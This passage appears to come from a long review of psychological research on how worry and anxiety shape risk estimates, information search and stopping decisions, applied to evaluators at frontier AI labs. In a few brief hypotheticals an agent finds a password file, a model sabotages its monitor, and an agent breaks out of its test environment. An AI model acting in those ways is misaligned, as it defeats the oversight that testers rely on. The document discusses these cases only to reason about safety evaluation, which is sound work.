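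The theories conflict over hard tasks. Schwarz, like Han and colleagues, expects worried or unhappy people to reason more carefully, while Eysenck and colleagues expect anxiety to impair difficult reasoning. On an easy task both could be right, because extra care is one form of extra effort. But deciding whether a frontier model is safe is presumably a hard task. It also takes far longer than the short laboratory tasks Eysenck and colleagues had in mind, and few people can sustain extra effort for months.

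Political scientists have a more favorable theory of anxiety. George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen developed affective intelligence theory to explain why voters sometimes follow their party and sometimes reconsider. As Neblo describes it in *The Weight of Passion*, the theory has two emotional systems. One runs habits, which enthusiasm sustains. The other watches for new threats, and when it detects one, anxiety interrupts the habit and prompts the person to reassess the situation.

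Marcus, Valentino and colleagues (2019), in *Applying the Theory of Affective Intelligence to Support for Authoritarian Policies*, argue that anger, like enthusiasm, makes people rely on habit. They predict that fearful people will search widely for current information and rely less on old loyalties. At an AI lab, the habits might include running a standard set of tests or believing that the company has to build superintelligence before its rivals do. If the theory is right, anxious staff will become more willing to question both. It would be wrong about these staff if they became more attached to those habits or read only what confirmed their fears.

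Neblo stresses that the theory covers moderate anxiety, not panic. He also points out that it doesn't clearly explain how people can be both anxious and enthusiastic about the same candidate. In the theory, anxiety comes from something new, while enthusiasm comes from recognizing a familiar pattern or seeing a plan succeed, and it is not obvious how one candidate can be both new and familiar. Many AI developers seem to feel both emotions about their own models. Chronic worry is also hard to explain with the theory, because someone who has worried about AI for ten years is hardly responding to a new threat, and the worry may have become a habit.

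Marcus and colleagues also don't think that deliberation always gives better results than habit. In the Peloponnesian War, Pericles persuaded the Athenians to break with tradition and shelter behind their walls instead of meeting the Spartan army in the field. The walls kept the Spartans out, but crowding helped plague spread through the city, and it killed perhaps a quarter of the Athenians, including Pericles.

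### Preparing for failure or avoiding the thought of it

Some people use their anxiety to prepare. Norem and Cantor, in *Anticipatory and Post Hoc Cushioning Strategies*, call this defensive pessimism and contrast it with an optimistic strategy. Optimists expect to do well and, if they fail, reinterpret the failure afterward. Defensive pessimists expect to do badly, so that failure will hurt their self-esteem less. They then work through what could go wrong in concrete, vivid detail, as Norem told Khazan in *The Upside of Pessimism* (2014). *Defensive pessimism* (1986) says the strategy's purpose is to keep anxiety from becoming debilitating.

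If defensive pessimists perform well because they rehearse how they might fail, then cheering them up or distracting them from this rehearsal should make them perform worse. A manager's reassurance before a launch could then harm the work of some of the best testers. The theory would be wrong if defensive pessimists did just as well without the rehearsal.

Defensive pessimism also makes people's risk estimates harder to use. Norem (2008), in *Defensive Pessimism, Anxiety, and the Complexity of Evaluating Self-Regulation*, calls it a motivated strategy, and a tester who says that a launch is bound to go wrong may be predicting failure as a way to prepare for it. Such forecasts could be badly calibrated and still lead to good preparation. But the theory is about people's own performance in situations they can prepare for, which describes a launch review reasonably well but not human extinction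 at some unknown date.

Thomas Borkovec suggested that people may worry in order to solve a problem, but that worrying often takes the place of solving it. Describing a disaster to oneself in words is less upsetting than picturing it, so people stick to words, and the relief encourages them to continue. *The nature of worry in generalized anxiety disorder* (1990) offered this explanation as a speculation. The explanation implies that habitual worriers will produce few concrete solutions, and that picturing the feared event will at first upset them more than worrying about it in words. It would be hard to defend if their worrying regularly led to workable plans.

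Worriers often believe that worrying helps them. *Psychotherapy for Generalized Anxiety Disorder* lists the functions they report, including preparation, motivation and a superstitious hope of preventing catastrophe. One patient worried on flights that the plane would crash and believed that it probably would if the worrying stopped. Every safe landing must have seemed to confirm this. AI developers who worry about each release and then see no disaster would find it similarly hard to learn whether the worrying had helped.

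*Worry and generalized anxiety disorder* proposes a rival theory, in which worry keeps bad feelings going, rather than dampening them as Borkovec proposed, so that no event can cause a sudden sharp increase. Researchers could test between the two theories by measuring how people feel while they worry. In both, people worry to manage their own emotions, and any benefit to their decisions is accidental. Both are also theories of a clinical disorder, which very few of the people in Greenberg's survey seemed to have.

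Defensive pessimism and avoidance can look identical to an observer, since both involve a lot of time thinking about failure. They should differ in how specific the thoughts are. Thinking "The agent could find the password in this file, so we should delete the file" is preparation, but repeatedly asking "What if we've missed something?" probably isn't.

### Organizations under threat

These theories concern individuals, while labs make their important decisions collectively. In 1981 the organizational researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that threats make organizations rigid. Leaders consult fewer sources and rely more on what they already believe, and fewer people make the decisions. The organization then does more of what it already knows how to do, which can work well against a familiar threat but badly when circumstances have changed.

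Under this theory, a lab would respond to an alarming incident by listening to fewer outsiders and leaving release decisions to a smaller group of executives. A lab that responded by inviting in more evaluators and giving more people a veto would be a counterexample. The response also depends on the kind of threat. Frontier labs are most experienced at training and releasing models, so the threat of a rival's launch might make them do that faster.

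This is nearly the opposite of what affective intelligence theory predicts for anxious individuals. Both might be true if staff become more open-minded while their organization becomes more rigid. Marcus and colleagues point out that threats cause anger as well as fear, and that anger strengthens habits, so an organization's rigidity might come from anger. It might also have no emotional cause, since executives can respond to a threat to their business without feeling anxious.

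### Where the predictions conflict

The table shows what each theory predicts when worry increases or, in the last row, when an organization comes under threat. A plus and a minus with the same letter mark opposite predictions.

| Theory | Risk estimates | Information search | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affect as information | Higher, unless people blame the feeling on something else | Longer or shorter, depending on the question they ask themselves | More careful (A+) |
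| Risk as feelings | May barely change while caution grows | No clear prediction | Feelings often override it |
| Appraisal tendencies | Higher with fear, lower with anger | Aimed at reducing uncertainty | Deeper, with fewer shortcuts (A+) |
| Attentional control | Probably higher if the evidence is ambiguous | Drawn toward threats | Slower, and worse on hard tasks (A−) |
| Affective intelligence | No clear prediction | Wider (B+) | Less reliance on habit (C+) |
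| Defensive pessimism | Deliberately gloomy | Focused on specific ways to fail | Ends in preparation (D+) |
| Worry as avoidance | Stay high, because people never examine the fear closely | Avoids vivid detail | Repetitive, with few solutions (D−) |
| Threat rigidity | No clear prediction | Narrower (B−) | Fewer people, more reliance on habit (C−) |

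## Experiments on risk estimates and risky choices

Several of these theories predict that worried people will see more danger or take fewer chances. Psychologists have tested this many times, usually by frightening students or measuring how anxious they already are, then asking them to estimate a risk or choose between gambles. Fearful people are more cautious on average, but the effect is modest and varies widely between experiments. Most of these experiments cannot show whether the extra caution was a mistake.

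### The average effect

Wake and colleagues took 136 results from their 68 samples. They counted either higher risk estimates or safer choices as caution, and the average correlation between fear and caution was 0.22. Fear would then account for about 5% of the variation in caution. Of two participants picked at random, the more fearful would also be the more cautious about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if fear made no difference.

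Individual correlations between fear and risk avoidance ranged from 0.84 to −0.52, with the negative values meaning that more fearful people took more risks. A standard measure of this spread was 1,211, compared with about 135 expected from chance alone. Wake and colleagues compared different types of study to explain the spread, mostly without success.

| Results compared | Average correlation with caution | Clear difference? |
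|---|---|---|
| People with anxiety disorders / other people's trait anxiety | 0.33 / 0.16 | Yes |
| Choices with real rewards / hypothetical choices | 0.31 / 0.14 | Yes |
| Choices / estimates | 0.19 / 0.17 | No |
| Estimates of likelihood / of how bad an outcome is | 0.17 / 0.18 | No |
| Known odds / unknown odds | 0.19 / 0.18 | No |
| Choices about gains / about losses | 0.23 / −0.05 | No, with only five results for losses |

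The figures for choices and estimates are similar, which doesn't support the idea that fear mostly affects behavior directly rather than through people's beliefs. But the two figures usually came from different studies, so they don't refute the idea either.

Anxious people differ from calm people in many ways besides anxiety, so the best evidence that fear causes caution comes from experiments that induced fear, for instance with frightening pictures or memories. In these experiments, the average correlation between fear and caution was 0.15, lower than the overall figure. Across 53 comparisons between a more fearful and a less fearful group, how much the groups differed in fear was almost unrelated to how much they differed in caution. The most frightened AI lab may therefore not be the most careful.

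Wake and colleagues also concentrated on incidental fear, which is fear unrelated to the decision being made. Their average is a reasonable guide to how fear left over from a bad night affects a reviewer's release decision, but a much poorer guide to how fear of the model itself affects it.

Wake and colleagues found little sign that researchers had hidden unwelcome results, but a more recent analysis found a much weaker effect. *Trait Anxiety and Domain-Specific Risk Taking*, a conference poster by Hurd, Price and De Jesus (2024), pooled ten samples of people who had completed a questionnaire about how likely they were to take various risks. The correlation between trait anxiety and risk taking was −0.04, meaning that anxious people took slightly fewer risks. Wake and colleagues had only two samples that used this questionnaire, and those averaged 0.28 in the direction of caution. The most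 likely reason for the difference is that two samples are too few to give a reliable average. But the effect also shrinks when nothing real is at stake, so it should be small in a questionnaire.

The effect in the poster was a little stronger for recreational risks (−0.12) and social risks (−0.15). Social risks on this questionnaire include disagreeing with an authority figure on a major issue. A tester who tells a director that a model isn't ready takes a similar risk, so anxiety could make testers slightly less likely to pass on a warning.

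The averages may also hide an effect of ambiguity. *The relationship between anxiety and risk taking is moderated by ambiguity* (2019) used a common laboratory game in which players earn money for each pump of a balloon but lose it if the balloon bursts. More anxious players took fewer risks when they knew little about the chance of bursting, but anxiety made no difference when players knew more. Wake and colleagues found no such pattern, but they compared studies that differed in many other ways, whereas this experiment varied the ambiguity itself. Nobody knows the odds in decisions about frontier models, so if the result is right, anxiety should matter a good deal there.

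### Grim news, fear and anger

The modern research goes back to Johnson and Tversky's 1983 experiment, in which people read grim newspaper stories. A story about one kind of death raised readers' risk estimates for unrelated causes as much as for that cause. This suggests that the story changed readers' mood, which then affected their other judgments, rather than teaching them about a particular hazard.

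Lerner and Keltner then showed that the effect of a bad mood depends on the emotion. In *Fear, anger, and risk*, fearful people gave pessimistic estimates and avoided gambles, while angry people did the opposite and resembled happy people more than fearful ones. This held both for people who were habitually fearful or angry and for people made to feel that way in the experiments. Some of the evidence was weak, because one of the four experiments had only 75 students and a few key results reached significance only under a lenient test.

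Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three experiments online with 780 Americans. Participants rated their chances of experiencing 23 events, such as getting cancer or doubling their income, compared with others of their age and sex. They also chose between two responses to a pandemic, one that would save a known number of people and one that would save either everybody or nobody, depending on chance.

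Fearful people were again more pessimistic about their own futures, with a correlation of −0.39 between fear and optimism. But they were about as willing as others to gamble in the pandemic problem, where the correlation between fear and risk-taking was −0.03. Chambers (2024), who handled the peer review, summed up the outcome in the title *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*. The replication suggests that a frightened reviewer at an AI lab may give a model a higher risk estimate but still accept as much risk as anyone else.

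The results for anger fit the theory less well. After Lu and colleagues controlled for fear and happiness, angrier people were more optimistic about good events but more pessimistic about bad ones. They were also more willing to gamble. If AI developers are similar, anger at their executives might lead them to take more chances with a model even if it doesn't change how dangerous they think the model is.

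The replication covered only lasting traits, so it could not test what happens when people become frightened or angry. Lerner and three other researchers had tested this with a national sample of Americans in the months after the September 11, 2001 attacks. They got some participants to dwell on what frightened them about the attacks and others on what made them angry. According to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003), the angry participants generally gave lower estimates of the risk of further attacks and supported tougher policies. The emotions also influenced estimates of unrelated risks, such as catching the flu.

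This is hard to reconcile with the pessimism of angry people in the replication. The results may differ partly because the national experiment compared angry people with frightened ones. Angry people can see less danger than frightened people but more than calm people.

In *The persistent use of negative affect by anxious individuals to estimate risk* (1998), Gasper and Clore found that attributing current anxiety to a source unrelated to the judgment lowered the risk estimates of people who were not usually anxious, but did not change the estimates of people who were. The usually anxious group was an exception to Schwarz's expectation that people discount a feeling once they know where it came from.

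Gasper and Clore concluded that people are readier to trust a feeling that is typical of them, even though habitually anxious people have the most practice at feeling anxious for no good reason. In their last experiment, attributing the anxiety to an irrelevant source reduced its influence on anxious people too, provided that participants thought the judgment should be based on facts rather than feelings. It may therefore be hard to correct the judgment of a developer who has been anxious for years by reminding them that the anxiety comes from somewhere else.

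### Higher estimates and more accurate ones

Worry can make a risk estimate more or less accurate, depending on what the estimate would have been without it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, and worry adds four percentage points to everyone's estimate. A reviewer who would have said 3% now says 7%, which is closer to the truth, while a colleague who would have said 12% now says 16%, which is further from it. An experiment that finds only that worried people give higher estimates therefore can't show whether worry made those estimates more accurate.

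Americans greatly overestimated their risk from terrorism after September 11. Lerner said in a radio interview carried by SDPB that people put their own chance of being a victim of a terrorist attack within the next year at about 30%. If they had been right, there would have been some 85 million victims. Angry people's estimates were presumably more accurate than frightened people's, but only because everyone overestimated the risk and angry people happened to give lower numbers. If there had been major attacks that year, the frightened people's estimates would have looked more accurate.

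In the data from Lu and colleagues, fear may have made people's estimates of their chances of bad events more accurate. Participants on average thought they were less likely than similar people to suffer these events, which can hardly be true of the whole group, and the more fearful participants were less prone to this error. But participants on average also thought they were less likely than others to enjoy the good events, and fear increased that error. Some of this may have nothing to do with optimism, because people tend to answer "unlikely" about anything rare, whether it is good or bad.

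Researchers need a task with a known level of danger to test whether anxiety makes people better judges. In *To risk or not to risk*, Notebaert, Masschelein and colleagues used bursts of noise. They tested 76 psychology students, 39 with high trait anxiety and 37 with low. On each trial, the shade of one colored rectangle showed how likely the noise was, from 20% to 100%, and that of another showed how loud it would be, from 60 to 100 decibels. Students could spend a virtual coin to cancel the noise, but then they had no coin for the next two trials, so it made sense to save it for noise that was both likely and loud.

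The anxious students were slightly better at matching their spending to the danger. They spent the coin less often than the others when the total danger was small and more often when it was greatest. Greater caution alone would have made them spend it more often at every level of danger. In signal detection terms, this looks like better discrimination and not just a lower threshold.

But the advantage was small. When likelihood and loudness each rose by one step, the chance of spending the coin rose by 3.5 percentage points more than their separate effects combined among anxious students, and by 2.5 points more among the others. Adjusted for age and gender, the difference between the groups was 0.9 points, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to 1.9. The anxious students may also have disliked the noise more, which would have given them a stronger reason to spend the coin carefully.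 A tester who cares more about an accident could likewise do better work without being any better at judging danger.

The students also didn't have to work out the danger themselves, because the colors showed it. On some trials, Notebaert and colleagues scrambled the colors so that nobody could tell how likely or how loud the noise would be. Students, including the anxious ones, then behaved as if the noise would be quieter than average. This conflicts with the balloon experiment, in which anxiety mattered only when the odds were unclear. Both experiments were small laboratory tasks. It would be useful to know which result holds up, because a team assessing a new model usually can't tell how likely or how severe any harm would be.

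### Learning from bad news

People also have to revise their estimates when they receive new evidence. In the usual experiment on this, participants estimate their chance of some misfortune, learn how common it is, and estimate again. They typically revise more after good news than after bad news. For example, someone who guessed 40% for burglary and learns that the figure is 30% typically moves much of the way toward it, while someone who guessed 20% moves less.

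Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, found that this neglect of bad news vanished when people felt threatened, both in the laboratory, where the researchers created the threat, and among firefighters on duty. People who reported more anxiety, and whose skin showed more physical arousal, took in bad news better. This is some of the best evidence that anxiety can improve judgment. An AI lab whose staff are enthusiastic about their product probably neglects bad test results to some extent, and a little fear might correct that.

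The COVID-19 pandemic provided a rough test outside the laboratory. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* compared 65 people who did a similar task during the pandemic with 58 who did it at another time. The optimistic bias faded here too, largely because people took less account of good news, and their revisions came closer to what probability theory recommends. Losing the bias this way would help developers less than learning to heed warnings, because they would learn less from reassuring test results than before. Anxiety may not explain the difference between the groups, since the pandemic changed much else in people's lives and different people took part in each period.

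Critics have argued that the optimistic update bias is only a product of the experimental method. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that it appears for positive as well as negative life events and that the critics' own methods were flawed. If the critics are right, it is unclear what disappeared under threat, but they would still have to explain why threatened people responded differently from everyone else.

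Anxious people seem to learn less well when the danger keeps changing. In *Anxious individuals have difficulty learning the causal statistics of aversive environments*, Browning, Behrens and colleagues (2015) had people learn which of two shapes was more likely to come with an electric shock. The odds stayed the same in one part of the experiment and kept switching in another. When odds switch often, a good learner gives more weight to the latest outcomes, because the older ones are out of date. People with high trait anxiety made this adjustment less than people with low trait anxiety did.

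This could be a serious handicap at a frontier lab, where each new model may behave differently from the last and an evaluator has to judge how quickly old evidence becomes outdated. Someone who adjusts too little might keep relying on what was true of an earlier model, or might treat one odd result from a familiar model as the start of a trend. Garrett's results and Browning's are compatible, since a person can take bad news seriously and still misjudge how long it will remain relevant.

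### When anxious people take more risks

In four of the studies that Wake and colleagues pooled, fearful people took significantly more risks. One of those studies, by Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez, suggests a reason. Participants could keep their money safe only by refusing to cooperate with someone else, so they had to choose between a financial risk and a social one. Fearful people took the financial risk. A reviewer who wants to delay a launch may face a similar choice, because delaying is safer for the public but could mean a quarrel with the whole team.

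Another explanation is reactive approach motivation, the theory that people who are anxious about one goal may pursue some reward more eagerly because doing so reduces their anxiety and makes them less sensitive to what could go wrong. In *Reactive Risk-Taking*, Leota, Nash and McGregor tested this with the balloon game. After a threat to their achievements or finances, participants with eager, reward-seeking personalities pumped the balloons further than similar people who had not been threatened.

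Frontier labs probably employ many people with this kind of personality, since they recruit ambitious researchers for an ambitious project. A worried researcher who responds by working even harder on the next model would fit the theory well. So would one who sincerely accepts the race argument, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell the two apart.

### From balloons to frontier models

The effects of worry could be larger or smaller at an AI lab than in these experiments. The average effect was about twice as large for choices with real rewards as for hypothetical ones, so it might be larger still when lives are at stake. But the stakes in a catastrophe are far greater than a few dollars, and stronger fear was not linked to greater caution, so a simple extrapolation is doubtful.

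Students in these games also get a lot of practice. Notebaert and colleagues gave each student at least 108 chances to spend a coin, and the students became better at matching their precautions to the danger over time. Nobody can practice on AI catastrophes, but some routine decisions at labs do resemble the experiments, such as whether to investigate another suspicious log after dozens that week. The results should apply better to those decisions than to one a company makes only once.

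Expertise might reduce the influence of feelings, as Schwarz expected, but these studies hardly test that. The firefighters were the only professionals studied, and they estimated their own chances of ordinary misfortunes, which firefighters aren't trained to judge. Their anxiety was at least part of their job. In most of the other experiments on induced fear, an experimenter had created the mood minutes earlier, which is a poor substitute for years of worry about superintelligence.

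The largest difference is probably that caution in most of the gambles means taking a safe option, such as keeping the $10 or leaving the balloon alone, while many AI developers do not think they have a safe option. A developer who fears losing control of a new model will want to hold it back, but an equally frightened developer who fears that a reckless competitor will get there first may want to release it. Knowing what developers are afraid of therefore probably helps more in predicting their decisions than knowing how afraid they are.

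## Experiments on the search for information

In most of the experiments on risk, researchers decided how much information participants had before making a judgment. Reviewers at an AI lab largely decide this themselves, by choosing which tests to run and when they have seen enough. Worry could make them gather more evidence, look for a different kind, or stop too early or too late. Psychologists have found that some anxious people read too little and others cannot stop checking, so it matters when each pattern appears.

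### Whether anxious people look for more

*Anxiety increases information-seeking in response to large changes* (Charpentier, Cogliati Dezza et al., 2022) reports a survey of 1,065 Americans, conducted in late March 2020, on how often they followed news about COVID-19. More anxious people followed it more often, but the difference was small. The top of a 100-point anxiety scale corresponded to answers about 0.9 points higher than the bottom, on a scale from 0 ("never") to 6 ("at least once an hour"). The pattern was similar a month later among the 700 people who answered again.

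This doesn't show that anxiety made people read more, since reading the news may have made them anxious. Anxious readers could also have been attracted to news of the pandemic either because it was bad or because the pandemic was a huge change.

Charpentier and colleagues separated the two with a stock-market game. In each of 200 rounds, 42 people who had invested in two of five imaginary companies watched the whole market rise or fall. They could then bid up to 99 pence either to see what their own shares were worth or to avoid seeing it. A higher bid made them more likely to get their choice. The market was only a rough guide to their shares, which moved with it 65% of the time.

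People with more trait anxiety did not pay more for information overall, and they were no more eager than others for bad news. But people tended to pay more after a large market move, especially if they were anxious. When the market move was one standard deviation larger, a person of average anxiety bid about 1.6 pence more, and a person one standard deviation more anxious bid about 2.5 pence more.

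In a second version with 48 people, half of them expected to give a five-minute talk on camera, on a surprise topic, to a panel of senior academics, though the talk never took place. Their average anxiety score rose from 9.8 to 16.4, while the other group's hardly changed. The more a person's anxiety had risen, the more they paid after large market moves, but again they did not pay more overall.

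Charpentier and colleagues call this evidence that anxiety causes the extra searching, but it is weaker than it looks because of how they analyzed the data. They randomly assigned people to expect the talk or not, but their analysis adjusted for that assignment and compared people by how much their anxiety had changed. People who react strongly to the prospect of a talk may also react strongly to a sudden change in the market, which could explain the extra searching even if anxiety doesn't cause it.

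Players also had no use for the information, because they could not sell their shares or change anything else, so they lost money whenever they paid to look. The game therefore measured how much people wanted to know, which may differ from how hard they would look for evidence that could improve a decision. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the extra searching may still be a useful habit, because anxious people learn less well when conditions keep changing and may need more information to keep up.

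### What anxious people look at

Anxiety about a subject seems to make people read more about it. In *Anxiety, Immigration, and the Search for Information*, Gadarian and Albertson (2014) made some Americans anxious about immigration and then let them browse a mock news website. The site carried stories on immigration and other subjects, and only some of the immigration stories were threatening.

*Anxiety and Democratic Citizenship*, a chapter of the two researchers' later book, reports that anxious people chose to read more immigration stories, especially ones about crime and undeserved welfare benefits. Anxious Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to read these stories, but only the Republicans became more likely to remember and agree with them.

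Gadarian and Albertson call this search biased, but they also suggest that people may prefer threatening stories because bad news is more useful for avoiding harm. Searching for bad news is reasonable for a safety tester, but it becomes a problem if the tester treats the results as a fair sample of the model's behavior.

A preference for alarming material can also reinforce itself. *Interactions between Health Searchers and Search Engines* (2017), an analysis of search-engine logs, found that people with medical worries were especially likely to click on alarming pages. Seeing such pages may have made people briefly less likely to seek medical care. However, *Anxious minds don't always fixate on danger, according to new study* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research in which anxious people could turn their attention away from threatening material if they had enough motivation.

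Anxiety can also lead people to read sources they usually disagree with. For *Anxiety and Information Seeking in an Autocracy*, Pop-Eleches, Robertson and Rosenfeld surveyed Russians twice during the pandemic. In the second survey, they made some people anxious before offering them articles about COVID-19. Anxiety led people to read more and to try new sources. Supporters of the government read more from independent media, and its opponents read more from state media. If AI developers are similar, worry about a model could lead them to consult critics they usually ignore. But the Russians were looking for ways to protect themselves from a disease, and developers have less personal reason to read a critic who thinks their company should stop.

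Other experiments have found that threatened people prefer reassurance, the opposite of the immigration result. In *Threatened individuals prefer positive information during Internet search*, Greving and Sassenberg had 114 German students describe a demanding situation they could not cope with, one they could cope with, or an ordinary situation. The students then read web pages about living organ donation, choosing from six positive, six negative and four neutral links.

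Students who had described a situation they could not cope with chose more positive links, relative to negative ones, than the other students. The effect was small, equivalent to about four students in ten swapping one negative link for a positive one. Whether this was a bias is debatable, because the threatened students chose almost equal numbers of positive and negative links, while the others leaned toward negative ones. The two groups did not clearly differ in how positive the information they later remembered was.

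*How Feeling Threatened Biases Our Internet Searches* (Center for Public Interest Communications, 2016) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers that is harder to dismiss. They took saliva samples from 41 students and told some of them that they could not tolerate a food additive, which did not actually exist. These students chose more reassuring links than students who had received no result. The links they tended to skip included those on which foods to avoid, information that a person with the condition would badly need.

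### Neglecting the uncertain option

People also gather information by trying things. Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023), in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, studied this with pairs of virtual slot machines, in one experiment with 501 people and another with 484. Some machines had a stable average payout, while the payout of others drifted over time. Labels told players which was which. Fan and colleagues modeled each choice as follows:

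chance of choosing machine 1 = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

V is how much better machine 1 looks than machine 2, RU is how much more uncertain machine 1's payout is than machine 2's, and TU is the total uncertainty about both machines. The function Φ turns the sum into a probability. A positive w₂ means players give the more uncertain machine a bonus, which makes sense because they have more to learn from it.

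Players with more bodily anxiety, such as sweating and palpitations, gave a smaller bonus. For someone whose bodily anxiety was one standard deviation above average, the bonus was roughly half the usual size in the first experiment and three quarters in the second. These players also stuck more consistently to whichever machine looked better. Worrying thoughts made no clear difference to either behavior, so a developer who worries constantly but feels physically calm might explore as much as other developers.

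The evidence for the smaller bonus is modest. Fan and colleagues made 12 comparisons in each experiment without correcting for the number, and this result only just reached significance in both. By chance alone, 12 comparisons would produce at least one false positive nearly half the time, though chance is less likely to produce the same false positive in both experiments.

In the second experiment, physically anxious players also noticed less of the difference in uncertainty between the two machines, which could be why they explored less. Fan and colleagues point out that avoidance then reinforces itself, because a player who ignores a drifting machine grows more uncertain about it as the last payout they saw goes out of date. A lab that keeps putting off tests of one ability would have a similar problem, since its old results would become less informative with each new model.

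### Stopping too soon and checking without end

In *Anxiety and Information Seeking*, Youngmann and Yom-Tov tracked mouse movements, which roughly indicate where people are looking, during more than 22,000 Bing searches by Americans about symptoms they said they had. For the most serious symptoms, 90% of people never got beyond the top 67% of the results page. People with harmless symptoms scanned over 95% of it, although useful results were spread similarly across the page in both cases.

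Youngmann and Yom-Tov inferred people's anxiety, rather than measuring it, from how serious doctors and a nurse considered each symptom. They checked this against how anxious 15 students thought they would feel. But serious symptoms are also urgent, and a person with chest pain should probably stop reading and call an ambulance, so the result may show people sensibly saving time. An engineer who shuts down a misbehaving agent after reading two lines of its log would also be sensibly saving time, but a reviewer who reads only the first page of a report before a release that could wait would not.

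In 1991 Frank Tallis, Michael Eysenck and Andrew Mathews proposed that habitual worriers have "elevated evidence requirements", meaning that they need more evidence than other people before they reach a conclusion. In their experiment, worriers were slow to decide that a target was absent from a display. People can report a target as soon as they see it, but before they report that it is absent, they have to decide that they have looked for long enough.

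Safety testing has the same asymmetry. A tester who catches a model sabotaging its monitor knows the model is unsafe, but one who has found nothing after a month must decide whether a month was enough. In a later psychological model, described by Tallis and Eysenck (2009) in *Worry*, requiring a lot of evidence prolongs both the sense of threat and the worry. Worried testers may therefore be especially slow to clear a safe AI model.

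Intolerance of uncertainty could have a similar effect. It is a tendency to find uncertain situations distressing, however unlikely or minor the bad outcome is. Rosen and Knäuper (2009), in *A Little Uncertainty Goes a Long Way*, manipulated it in 153 students by giving them a questionnaire with slanted wording and then false feedback on how well they tolerated uncertainty. The students next read about an invented sexually transmitted infection, in a version that left them either very unsure or fairly sure whether they had it.

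Students who believed they tolerated uncertainty badly and were also unsure about the infection sought the most information and worried the most. Those in the opposite condition did both the least. Rosen and Knäuper see the extra searching as healthy because it included a willingness to be screened. It would become endless checking only if no answer ever satisfied the person.

Needing extra evidence does not necessarily worsen a person's judgment. Charpentier and colleagues cite a study of young people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who demanded more evidence before deciding and performed better at gathering information as a result. In some tasks, most people may stop gathering evidence too early, and a worrier's reluctance to stop would then be an advantage.

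### Preferring not to know

Economists call the avoidance of unwelcome information the "ostrich effect". Niklas Karlsson, George Loewenstein and Duane Seppi found that Scandinavian investors looked up their portfolios less often when the market was flat or falling than when it was rising. Players in the stock-market game behaved similarly, paying more to see their shares when the market had gone up. Anxiety did not clearly strengthen this tendency. One of two analyses of the second version suggested that it did, but the other did not, so Charpentier and colleagues advise caution. Calm people may therefore also avoid unwelcome information.

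The best-known medical example is Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited disease of the brain. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene for it, and a reliable test has existed since 1993. In early surveys, most people at risk said they would want such a test, but only a minority have taken it. No treatment can prevent the disease, so someone might understandably prefer to keep hoping they don't have the gene.

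The result would still help people plan their lives. Emily Oster and two colleagues found that untested people at risk tended to make decisions about retirement and other matters as if they did not have the gene. Refusing a test does not prove dread, though, because some people have practical reasons, such as fear of losing insurance, and others may see little use in knowing.

People who were more afraid of cancer were more willing to have a colonoscopy after reading about bowel cancer online, according to *When fear is googling too, the motivation for cancer screening rises* (2018), a press release from the German science news service idw. The researchers also found that frightened people concentrate on positive information when they search. Reassurance may therefore sometimes give people the courage to get tested.

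Rosen and Knäuper cite a similar result among women with an abnormal cervical smear. Those who said the uncertainty made them nervous were four times as likely to follow medical advice.

### When each pattern appears

Two conditions might explain the differences: whether the anxiety is about the matter being searched, and whether people can act on what they find.

| Situation | Anxiety about the matter searched? | Could people act on the information? | Typical behavior of anxious people |
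|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-market game | No | No | Looked more after large changes, but not overall |
| Immigration news | Yes | Only politically | Read more, especially threatening stories |
| COVID-19 news in Russia | Yes | Yes | Read more, including opposing sources |
| Organ donation pages | No | Not in the experiment | Chose slightly more reassuring pages |
| Invented food intolerance | Yes | Yes, as far as they knew | Chose more reassuring pages |
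| Slot machines | No | Yes | Explored uncertain machines less, if the anxiety was bodily |
| Alarming symptoms | Yes | Yes, often urgently | Read less of the page |
| Huntington's test | Yes, if they were anxious | Not to prevent the disease | Mostly declined |

The first condition, that people are anxious about the subject they are searching, helps explain how much they search. Anxiety about immigration or COVID-19 increased reading about those subjects, while anxiety about giving a talk did not increase the demand for financial information in general. But the condition doesn't explain whether people look for threats or reassurance, since the students with the supposed food intolerance were also anxious about the subject they were searching.

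The second condition explains the contrast between colonoscopies and Huntington's tests fairly well, but it fails for the food intolerance, because knowing which foods to avoid would have been useful. In Greving and Sassenberg's experiments, threatened people are those who feel unable to cope with what a situation demands. The search for information may therefore depend on whether people feel able to act on bad news, not on whether they really can. Nobody seems to have varied both conditions in one experiment, so this remains a guess.

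### Which tests to run, and when to stop

No experiments seem to have tested how worried evaluators choose tests for AI models, so applying these results to labs requires inference. Anxious evaluators would probably ask for many more tests when a new model is much more capable than the last one, but not when each model is only slightly more capable. Anxiety alone might not lead anyone to notice when several small increases add up to a large one.

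Evaluators may also concentrate on dangers that have already frightened them. After an agent has broken out of its test environment, a worried team might run a dozen more breakout tests and fail to test for a less familiar danger. The immigration experiment suggests this could happen, and the slot-machine results suggest it more weakly.

Labs can act on a bad test result, as OpenAI did when it strengthened its safeguards for Astra, so their tests are more like a colonoscopy than a Huntington's test. But individual evaluators may feel unable to change anything. If they expect executives to release the model regardless of the results, a bad result would only distress them, and they might stop looking for one.

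When to stop testing depends on whether another result could change the decision. In the earlier example, 10% of the lab's models are dangerous and missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as blocking a safe one, so the lab should block any model with more than about a 4.8% chance of being dangerous. Suppose each of its tests catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones.

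| Results so far | Chance that the model is dangerous | Chance if it fails the next test |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 10% | 33% |
| One pass | 1.4% | 5.9% |
| Two passes | 0.17% | 0.8% |

After one pass, a second test is worth considering because a failure would raise the chance back above the 4.8% limit. After two passes, even a failed third test would leave the chance far below that limit, so a reviewer who insists on a third test delays the release without any benefit.

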